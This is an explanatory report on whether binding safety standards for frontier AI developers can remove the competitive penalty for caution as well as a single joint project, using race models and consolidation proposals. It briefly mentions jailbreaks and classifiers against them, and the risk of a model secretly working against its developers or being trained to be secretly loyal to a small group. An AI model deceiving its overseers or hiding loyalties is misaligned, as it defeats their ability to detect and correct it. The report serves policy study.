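# Binding safety standards for all AI developers as an alternative to a single joint project

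## Why caution costs a developer ground, and four ways to prevent it

Binding safety standards for artificial intelligence are legal rules that set a minimum level of care for every company building the most capable AI models. The main argument for them is that competition can discourage caution. A company that takes extra time to make a model safe may lose customers to a rival that does not, and if it expects this, it has a reason to take less care. Another answer is to merge the competitors into a single joint project, which would remove the rivalry. Anyone designing the standards has to ask whether legal minimums can solve the same problem while the companies stay separate.

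### What frontier developers do, and what safety work costs

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The developer uses thousands of specialised chips to train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, trains it further to follow instructions, and then sells access to it. By then, the developer has usually started work on the next model.

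OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its GPT-6 Astra model gives a fair idea of what safety work involves. The company tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws, and concluded that it could do so across many well-protected systems. It therefore isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and made Astra pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before staff could use it. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions, and had testers inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks that still worked. Since release, it has monitored all the work in which Astra operates other software for customers. OpenAI notes that this takes significant computing power.

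Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, time and performance a developer gives up to make a model safe. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, separates three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much worse the safer model does at some task. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one fit to release. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but the same work later took about three because the tools had already been built.

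The tax can fall sharply. Anthropic screens the inputs and outputs of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller programs that look for dangerous content. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic later put the overhead at roughly 1 per cent. Some alignment training even pays for itself, since customers mostly prefer a model that follows instructions. But Leike also warns that today's techniques will stop working on sufficiently capable models. Reducing the overhead of those techniques will then be of little help.

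### The alignment tax and the penalty for caution

The alignment tax exists however the industry is organised. Even a company with no rivals would have to run the tests and would earn nothing from a model while running them. The penalty for caution, by contrast, is what a developer loses to rivals because it takes more care than they do, and it exists only when some rival avoids the tax.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, finish equally capable models on the same day. Customers will spend $100 million a month on models of this class, split evenly when both are on sale. A wants two more months of testing, which will cost it $20 million in staff and computing. If B also tests for two months, each laboratory spends $20 million and forgoes $100 million in sales. That is a heavy alignment tax, but neither laboratory gains on the other. If B releases at once, A still loses $120 million, while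 B takes in $200 million that it can spend on its next model. And if a fifth of the customers A would have had stay with B, A earns $40 million a month from then on instead of $50 million. The penalty for caution is that lost $10 million a month and B's head start on the next model.

A will remember this next time. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, describes the sequence in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*: a company that tests for six months loses market share to one that tests for three, cuts its own testing to three months, then to two, then to one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out what makes this a collective action problem. Once every company has cut back, each holds roughly the position it would have held anyway, and all of them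 are selling riskier products. (Formal models of such races come in the next section.)

The penalty has several parts, and a remedy can remove one while leaving another. The example shows lost lead time most plainly. Being first lets a developer build up customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and secure chips, data and researchers before others do. The value of being first is uncertain. Askell and her colleagues concede that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and see what the market wants. Where that holds, a two-month delay does a developer little harm, and there is much less pressure to join a race to the bottom.

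Caution can lose a developer revenue even when it causes no delay. Leike suggests that being even 10 per cent more expensive than competitors might lose a developer many customers in the long run, since business customers can switch models easily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic dialled back some safeguards in September 2026 after customers complained about how often its models refused requests. Its new models would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions. Some of that drop may come from more accurate safeguards rather than looser ones, so the figure alone does not measure the penalty for caution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a more direct case from February, when President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's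 technology. The company had refused to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The lost sales count as a penalty for caution to the extent that other developers accepted the terms Anthropic refused.

Caution can also make it harder for a developer to attract investment and staff. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the investment research firm Morningstar advised readers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. An investor who expects safeguards to do this will pay less for the shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found from the company's share prospectus that its central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. The effect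 on staff is less clear, because caution also attracts people, as Anthropic's recruiters have found.

Ordinary commercial incentives do encourage caution, since buyers want products that work and an accident ruins a reputation. Askell and her colleagues argue that these incentives are likely to be weaker for AI than elsewhere because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. They also argue that drug companies, which gain by being early too, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept.

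### Four remedies

A safety floor, meaning a minimum set of safety measures that the law requires of every developer it covers, does this directly. If both laboratories were required to run A's tests, B could no longer win A's customers by skipping them, and A's shareholders could not reasonably ask A to skip them either. A floor therefore mainly addresses lost revenue and lost investment. Whether it also protects lead time depends on how the legislature writes it. As Bores described the RAISE Act while it awaited the governor's signature, companies spending over $100 million on training the most capable models would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests found unreasonably dangerous. The state could sue companies that failed to comply. But each company would write its own plan, and nothing in that outline would stop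 A from planning six months of tests and B three.

Licensing is meant to stop a developer from gaining a lead by testing less. Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train, use or release a covered model until an authority approves. B gains nothing by finishing its tests early if the authority will not accept thin ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, moves toward this by recommending that third parties decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. The weakness of licensing is that the authority's speed can also affect who leads. If it takes one month to review B's application and three to review A's, B gains the lead that the rule was supposed to prevent.

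A mutual commitment is a promise by several developers to take the same safety measures without being legally required to. In principle it can cover every part of the penalty, since A and B can promise each other anything, including a common release date. Anthropic's policy contains conditional promises of this sort, which apply where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". But B gains most from breaking its promise while A is keeping its own. Such agreements must also comply with competition law, which restricts deals between rivals.

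Consolidation means merging frontier development into a single national or international project so that its members no longer race each other. Members then don't lose lead time, revenue, staff or investment to each other by being cautious, because A and B share one release date and one budget. The alignment tax remains, and the project can still lose ground to any developer outside it.

### Whether competition can raise standards by itself

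Some people in the industry think competition can also raise safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for a "race to the top", and restates the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When one company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. He also argues that a company known for a responsible practice can attract good candidates it would otherwise have lost, and that its competitors then copy the practice to win them back. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few of these messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

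There is evidence that one developer's voluntary safety practices can spread to others and become a basis for law. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger level. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of its own record. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

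But this process of imitation is slow, and it stops working where safety becomes expensive. Meta published its first framework seventeen months after Anthropic's. An average improvement over time is little comfort to laboratory A if B has not improved. Imitation also works best on practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published policy, but can hardly tell whether a company ran its tests for eight weeks or for three.

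Anthropic's own experience supports the reply. Its original framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that the stronger ones needed for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its current policy sets out what the whole industry should do and adds that Anthropic cannot commit to doing it unilaterally. So the race to the top moved the industry while the steps were manageable, but Anthropic, which believed in it most, declined to take the more demanding ones alone. Amodei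 now also asks for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed.

A legal minimum does not have to end the race to the top. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes uniform, enforceable standards, with market rewards for companies that exceed them. This could let A keep winning staff and customers by doing more than the law requires, without letting B compete by falling short of it.

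### Three tests

Whether a remedy removes the penalty for caution, or merely moves it, depends on the answers to three questions.

A binding standard should make every rival bear the alignment tax for the same measures, but applying the same wording to everyone does not always achieve this. A $20 million set of tests is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but may ruin a newcomer, so a uniform rule can itself favour the largest developers. For this reason, Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, though any exempt developer avoids a cost that its rivals bear.

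A remedy should equalise timing, so that neither developer can get to market sooner by being less careful. If the law makes both laboratories run the same tests but lets each sell its model while the tests continue, the one that waits for results still loses two months.

The rule also has to reach every serious rival, because a third laboratory, C, in a country without the rule could gain ground on A and B just as B did on A. Askell and her colleagues observe that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a national rule may move development elsewhere rather than make it safer. Governments feel the same pressure as companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a country may hesitate to adopt measures that slow its developers if it thinks others are not adopting them. A merger has this problem too, since a joint project of A and B would still be racing C.

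## Calculating when equal rules remove the penalty

When a rule binds both laboratories, A and B, the safety it adds depends on how far ahead A is, how much B minds losing, and how close they are to the nearest outsider, a competing developer not bound by the rule. Simple mathematical models of technology races assign numbers to these factors. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but we can use them to calculate when a safety floor does as well as a merger and to identify which assumptions the result depends on.

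### A race without rules

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is its speed with no precautions, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c minus s wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 minus the winner's s. The losers' safety does not matter, because their systems come too late to do harm.

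A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses a safe race gets 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capability and safety are in the same units, so both can be converted to time. If complete safety would take ten months, a safety level of 0.25 takes two and a half months, and a lead of 0.2 is a lead of two months.

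Suppose that A leads B by 0.2, that enmity is 0.8, and that both know each other's capability. A chooses safety s. If B accepts defeat, it can expect 0.2 times s, since it gets 0.2 when A succeeds and nothing otherwise. To overtake, B must pick a safety level just below s minus 0.2, and its expected payoff is then about s minus 0.2. Overtaking pays better when

s − 0.2 > 0.2 × s, that is, when s > 0.25.

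In general, B overtakes A when s is greater than the lead divided by e. A's payoff rises with its safety as long as it wins, so A sets its safety at that limit, or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Here A's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent.

If A raised its safety to 0.5, B would overtake it with a safety level of about 0.3, and A's expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.06 as a penalty for its caution. Even the 0.25 is not guaranteed, because it comes from the safest of several stable outcomes. If A expects B to drop all precautions, A has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

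Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. As long as µ is below e, the average risk with n teams is 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)). If µ is 0.6 and e is 0.8, the risk is 75 per cent with two teams, 81 per cent with three and 88 per cent with five. They concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way of reducing their number, and that building trust or sharing technology could lower enmity. In a model by Polborn (2025), by contrast, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which outcomes are stable in that model, so a safety floor would need to cover that player to be effective.

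### Adding a floor, and then an outsider

Armstrong and his colleagues did not model regulation, so the calculations in this part add a safety floor, a minimum value of s, to their model.

Suppose the safety floor is 0.7 for both laboratories. B can then overtake A only if A's safety is above 0.9. A therefore goes to 0.9 and still wins, and the risk falls from 75 to 10 per cent. A exceeds the legal minimum because the rule lets it use its lead for precautions without losing. The penalty for caution disappears between 0.7 and 0.9, but above 0.9 B could again win by being less careful. A floor of 0.8 would let A go to 1 and still win.

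Laboratory A's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.9 and laboratory B's from 0.05 to 0.18, although B still loses the race. Each would vote for the rule if it were sure that the rule bound the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, likewise found that well-placed standards can benefit everyone who has to meet them, though weak standards that apply only to firms adapting a model can backfire. A safety floor below 0.05 would do nothing, however, because B's safety is already 0.05 in the safest stable outcome without a rule.

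Suppose a third laboratory, C, is outside the law's reach and trails A by 0.3. While A stays at 0.9, C can win with safety just under 0.6. A then cuts its safety to get back in front, C cuts again, and so on until A reaches the legal minimum of 0.7. C wins with safety of about 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. C does better by overtaking, because losing to A would have given it only 0.14.

The floor holds only if C is too far behind for this to be worthwhile. When A is at the floor, C can expect the floor minus its gap if it overtakes, and (1 − e) times the floor if it does not. It stays behind when

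gap ≥ e × floor, which here is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

If complete safety takes ten months, a floor that requires seven months of safety work is secure only against outsiders at least 5.6 months behind. Each extra month of required work adds 0.8 months to how far behind outsiders must be. The section on developers in other countries covers how far behind real outsiders are.

A floor that fails in this way can still reduce the risk. In the example it falls from 75 to 60 per cent, because C needs to cut fewer corners to beat a rival that the law has slowed down. That assumes C knows exactly how much it has to cut and spends everything else on safety, which is generous to an unregulated developer. If C trails by 0.5 instead, it has to go down to about 0.2 to win, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. With these numbers, a floor of 0.7 creates more risk than no rule when C's gap is between 0.45 and 0.56.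 The leader, A, is worse off in either case. When C wins at 0.4, the floor reduces A's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.08, so A would have a good reason to campaign against the law.

### A joint project with the same numbers

Suppose A and B merge, and the joint project has A's capability. C is its only rival, so the original formula applies with the gap between the project and C in place of the lead. If C trails by 0.3, the project's safety is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and the risk is 62.5 per cent. If pooling researchers and chips doubles the gap to 0.6, safety is 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If there is no outsider, the project has no rival and chooses complete safety.

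| Case (A leads B by 0.2, enmity 0.8) | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, with or without C 0.3 behind | A | 0.25 | 75% |
| Floor of 0.7, no outsider | A | 0.9 | 10% |
| Floor of 0.7, C 0.3 behind | C | about 0.4 | about 60% |
| Floor of 0.7, C 0.5 behind | C | about 0.2 | about 80% |
| Floor of 0.7, C 0.56 behind | A | 0.7 | 30% |
| Floor of 0.7, C 0.6 behind | A | 0.75 | 25% |
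| Floor of 0.2, C 0.3 behind | A | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Joint project, C 0.3 behind | Project | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Joint project, pooling widens C's gap to 0.6 | Project | 0.75 | 25% |
| Joint project, no outsider | Project | 1 | 0% |

For the same gap to C, the joint project is no safer than a well-chosen floor. With C 0.3 behind, any floor between 0.175 and 0.375 gives the same safety as the project, because B can no longer push A down and C is the only remaining threat. With C 0.6 behind, the floor of 0.7 gives the same safety as the project, 0.75. In this model, then, the project beats a good floor only to the extent that it leaves C further behind. The project does have one practical advantage, since nobody has to guess the right level. It can lower its safety when C catches up, whereas a statutory floor of 0.7 stays at 0.7 and lets C win the race.

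Reducing the time that safety work takes has the same effect as widening the gap. If each unit of safety took half as much time, C's gap of 0.3 would count as 0.6, and the floor of 0.7 would hold. The falling alignment tax described earlier therefore matters to a legislator, because the less time the required measures take, the closer an outsider can be without overtaking.

Lower enmity also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the Armstrong model a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge reduces both the value of winning and the harm of losing. Suppose developers pledge half the prize, and would mind the causes gaining it half as much as they would mind a disaster. Enmity then falls from 0.8 to about 0.53, and A's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The merger gives the same improvement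 when C is 0.3 behind, but this example has no C. Bova and his colleagues also found that developers have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous.

### If safety or capability is hidden

The floor in these calculations works because B never goes below 0.7, which requires inspectors who can measure safety. If they cannot tell 0.7 from 0.5, B can drop to 0.5 unnoticed and A has to drop from 0.9 to 0.7 to stay ahead, which triples the risk to 30 per cent. The model also treats safety as one number, although a real rule covers some precautions and leaves out others. A later section covers models in which developers compete on the precautions that the rules leave out.

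Armstrong and his colleagues found that the teams in their model were safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with µ at 0.6 and e at 0.8, their formulas give an average risk of 62.5 per cent in that case, 75 per cent when every team knows every team's capability, and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. A leader cuts its safety when it can see a rival close behind, and has less reason to when it doesn't know how capable anyone is.

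Setting a legal minimum of 0.7 for safety reverses the result for the same two teams. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both stay at the minimum, because going higher might lose them the race, and the risk is 30 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can see how much safety it can add and still win, and the average risk falls to 12.5 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues' finding is therefore a poor argument against making developers disclose their capabilities when there is a legal minimum, though it is a better one when there is none.

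Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to favour disclosure. In their model, two firms can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, so there is no single winner.

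The result depends on how quickly the danger grows. When it grows slowly, racing is the only stable pattern of the kind studied. When it grows quickly, both firms hold back without any rule, because each would rather keep its profits than risk them. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Secrecy therefore makes a continuing race more dangerous, although it makes a one-off race safer. The continuing race is probably the better guide for frontier developers, since they compete over successive models.

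### When rivals share the market

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that one team takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that most models assume a winner-takes-all contest or an arms race, and that AI development need not follow either pattern. Several frontier developers, for example, sell competing AI models.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that share a market. Each can release its AI system now or spend a period testing it first. A firm with a safe system and the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe and costs the firm L in liability, after which the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases early keeps a share k of the later market if its system turns out to be safe, where k is more than half. The two systems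 may also share flaws, since the firms build them in similar ways.

In their simplest case, tests detect every unsafe system. If each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe and L is 1, releasing now loses 0.10 on average (0.45 minus 0.55), so two firms acting together would wait. A firm acting alone must also consider the later market. If the systems share every flaw, there is a 45 per cent chance that both are safe and the firms end up competing. If an early firm would then keep 80 per cent of customers instead of half, releasing first is worth 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.135. That is more than 0.10, so each firm releases immediately whatever the other does.

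If the systems' flaws are unrelated, both are safe only about 20 per cent of the time, and the gain from being first drops to 0.06. Each firm then releases only if it expects the other to. Two firms that release together split the market and the expected loss, so each loses 0.05, which is less than the gain of 0.06. A firm that releases alone has an expected loss of 0.10, which is more than the gain. Choi and his colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the flaws are fully shared again but the early firm keeps only 60 per cent of customers, the gain is 0.045 and both firms wait.

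A rule that forbids release before testing would produce the same outcome as a merger in all three situations. In the first, the rule would need to be strict, because each firm is tempted to break it even if its rival complies. In the second, where fear of missing out drives the race, a believable assurance that the rival will wait is enough, because neither firm then wants to release before testing.

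Competition can also make firms too slow. When tests are poor and the systems are likely to share flaws, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. A merged firm would sometimes release when two separate firms would hold back, and a rule requiring more delay would not fix that. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms in the model first rush, then hold back too much, and finally all wait, as a merged firm would. The paper nevertheless suggests that regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified where the harm is large, because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of being first.

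A merger would remove the race between developers, but in the same model a single firm still releases too early if it is liable for too little of the harm. If the firm's profit is counted as 1, its incentives match society's only when its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the benefit to consumers. If a catastrophe causes harm of 10 and a safe system benefits consumers by 1, liability should be 5. In a single period without tests, a monopolist liable for only 1 would release a system with up to a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, although release is bad for society above 17 per cent.

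The result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. That would not be true of an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. The firms also choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide their effort between speed and safety. It finds that consolidation and limits on resources can each improve welfare, but only in some environments.

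### When safe behaviour spreads by itself

The firms in these models calculate their best move, but other researchers assume that developers copy whoever is doing well. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers meet in pairs and race through a number of rounds towards a large prize. Some always take precautions and others never do, and a strategy spreads when the developers using it earn more. Unsafe developers advance faster, by a factor v, but have a probability p of a setback that makes them lose everything they have earned. The most interesting results come when the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way.

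Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as quickly as two safe ones, and keep it with probability 1 − p. Safe development is therefore better for the pair when v(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But for safe behaviour to spread, it must also do well against unsafe developers, who take the whole prize when the two types meet. This raises the threshold for p to 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

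The thresholds divide races into three types. Above 78 per cent, unsafe developers suffer so many setbacks that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everybody would be better off being safe but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, taking the risk is beneficial on average, and a rule against it suppresses useful work. The middle range grows as the number of competitors rises, because a single unsafe developer in a group is enough to win the race.

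When the prize is distant, developers depend mainly on the income from each round. How often unsafe developers get caught then matters most, because a caught developer loses that round's income. Safe behaviour spreads more easily, sometimes even where faster and riskier work would have produced more. Han and colleagues suggest monitoring less in such cases.

The advice to leave low-risk races alone needs care because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. Developers may reasonably accept a 30 per cent chance of losing their own earnings in return for finishing sooner, but the people who would suffer from a serious AI accident are mostly not developers, and the model doesn't count their losses. The basic version also puts the whole setback on the unsafe developer. The results largely hold when competitors share it, but that version still leaves out everyone else. The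 three types are useful for deciding whether a rule about ordinary product failures is worth having, but much less useful for catastrophes.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compared two ways for safe developers to intervene. They could slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or they could help a safe one move faster. Either choice also slowed the developer that intervened. Slowing down unsafe rivals worked better in most of the middle range, and if the sanction was strong enough to stop them completely, safe behaviour won throughout that range. But very effective sanctions also discouraged risk-taking in low-risk races, where it was beneficial, while rewards did not. The paper recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a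 technology is, and strong sanctions for technologies known to be risky, such as new aircraft and medical products.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports a third option, in which developers choose whether to promise to be safe and only those who break a promise face sanctions. In the model, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without discouraging it in low-risk races. A mandatory floor applies to every developer it covers, whether or not they promised to be safe.

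Experiments on whether people behave like these models are only starting to appear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps but added to the chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

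In data from 338 participants, players were considerably more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need repeating. Players also risked only their own winnings, not anyone else's safety. If the pattern holds for companies, stopping the least careful competitor would prevent more unsafe choices than warning all of them about the danger, because rivals can't copy an unsafe move that a rule has prevented.

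## What a single joint project would change

The worked example reduced a merger to one number, the distance to the nearest outsider. Actual proposals for consolidation must also specify who joins, who governs the project and what other companies may still do.

### National, Western and international versions

Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any economically useful task that people can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2024) compares one AGI project with several. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

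The two authors defined centralising as merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. A reader objected in the comments that very strict regulation amounts to centralising, because a central body then decides who may train which models. Davidson replied with a narrower definition, under which only one project does pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Under this definition, a country that licenses every large training run but lets several companies carry them out has not centralised, so a joint project remains distinct from even a very strict safety floor.

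A national project has one government in charge. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) describes an American version that would pool private companies' computing power. At its peak, it would spend about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. In November 2024, an advisory commission recommended that the US Congress set up a similar project.

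Davidson and Hadshar treat a Western project as almost equivalent to an American one, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for a serious developer to emerge outside the United States and China. If serious Western developers were spread over several countries, a merger would do more good, since no single government could regulate them all, but it would also concentrate more power.

In an international project, several governments sponsor and oversee the work. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a version that would not need a treaty, in which people and governments around the world buy shares in one leading company. Governments could help the company get ahead by subsidising it, limiting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether one such company would be better than several.

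### How a merger could remove the penalty

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much would be gained if AI labs had no rivals. In its model, three labs divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, following a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each lab gains by arriving early but considers only its own share of the risk its speed creates. If all three followed the pace that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. A single owner with the same aim would have reason to choose that pace.

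Gan also calculated the risk if every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety, five times the normal share, but may still go as fast as it likes. The risk falls only to 54 per cent. In this model, a minimum standard for safety work achieves a small part of the benefit of a merger, while a common speed limit achieves all of it. The figures illustrate a pessimistic scenario. The model also includes no developer outside the project or the common rules, and a project that took 69 months would need its nearest rival to be years behind or to slow down too.

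Reducing the number of rivals may also help, even if more than one remains. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources increases the risk of disaster above that number and reduces it below. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the researchers favour limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. They also see a case for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms would respond by being more cautious.

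A merger could also widen the lead over outsiders. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that combining American companies' computing would give the project four to five times as much as the largest developer had, bringing forward the growth in training runs by about a year. They thought that if spending matched Apollo's peak, about $244 billion a year, the project could do a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. In the worked example, where complete safety takes ten months, a project can complete all the safety work once the nearest outsider is eight months behind, so a gain of a year would be ample.

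However, a year's gain in computing probably means less than a year's lead in capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. Berg and Ho note that developers must do smaller preparatory runs before a very large one, and that these take time whatever the budget. People also disagree about whether a merged project would be well run. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post argued it would probably be worse managed than the best of several competing companies. Another blamed decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion on governments putting most of their money into one reactor design, though others replied that the materials and electronics fusion needed did not exist yet.

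If a rival steals a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, the developer loses its lead and the months it meant to spend on safety. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and can count on more government help. But Davidson and Hadshar think it might provoke earlier and more determined attacks, and it could have more staff to monitor. A national project might hire 1,000 people, compared with 300 across three labs of 100 staff each.

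A commenter answered that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. In an invented example, a hacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single project. Against three projects, the hacker has to divide the effort and might have a 33 per cent chance at each, but would still have a 70 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that each project only has to be secure enough. They expected that the US government could give very strong protection to between two and five projects. It could do this by making security part of a safety floor.

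Finally, a joint project can use its lead for safety without proving anything to a competitor. Under binding standards, a company that slows down has to trust inspectors to catch a rival that doesn't. Researchers in a joint project can stop and investigate if they see early signs that a model is secretly working against them. Commenters pointed out that fewer people have to agree to a pause when there is only one project, although a government that closely supervised several companies could perhaps stop them all.

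A joint project would be free to pause, but it might not do so. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a government that merges its developers to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead. The project would also have no independent inspector unless someone created one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors and a team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. A joint project would therefore need something like its own minimum safety standards.

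### Why Davidson and Hadshar lean against it

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody should be confident about whether centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single joint project would control more resources than any company does today, and no competing lab would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have less access to them. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. A small group inside could use the most advanced systems to seize power, or train them to be secretly loyal to the group, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI progress is very fast and stays concentrated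 in the leading project, that project could become a world government in practice.

Rules could limit this power. For example, the government could let many companies sell access to the project's models and ban the project from political lobbying. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a very powerful project would follow such rules. A company with competitors must sell good models or lose business, while a policy that requires a monopoly to sell them can be reversed.

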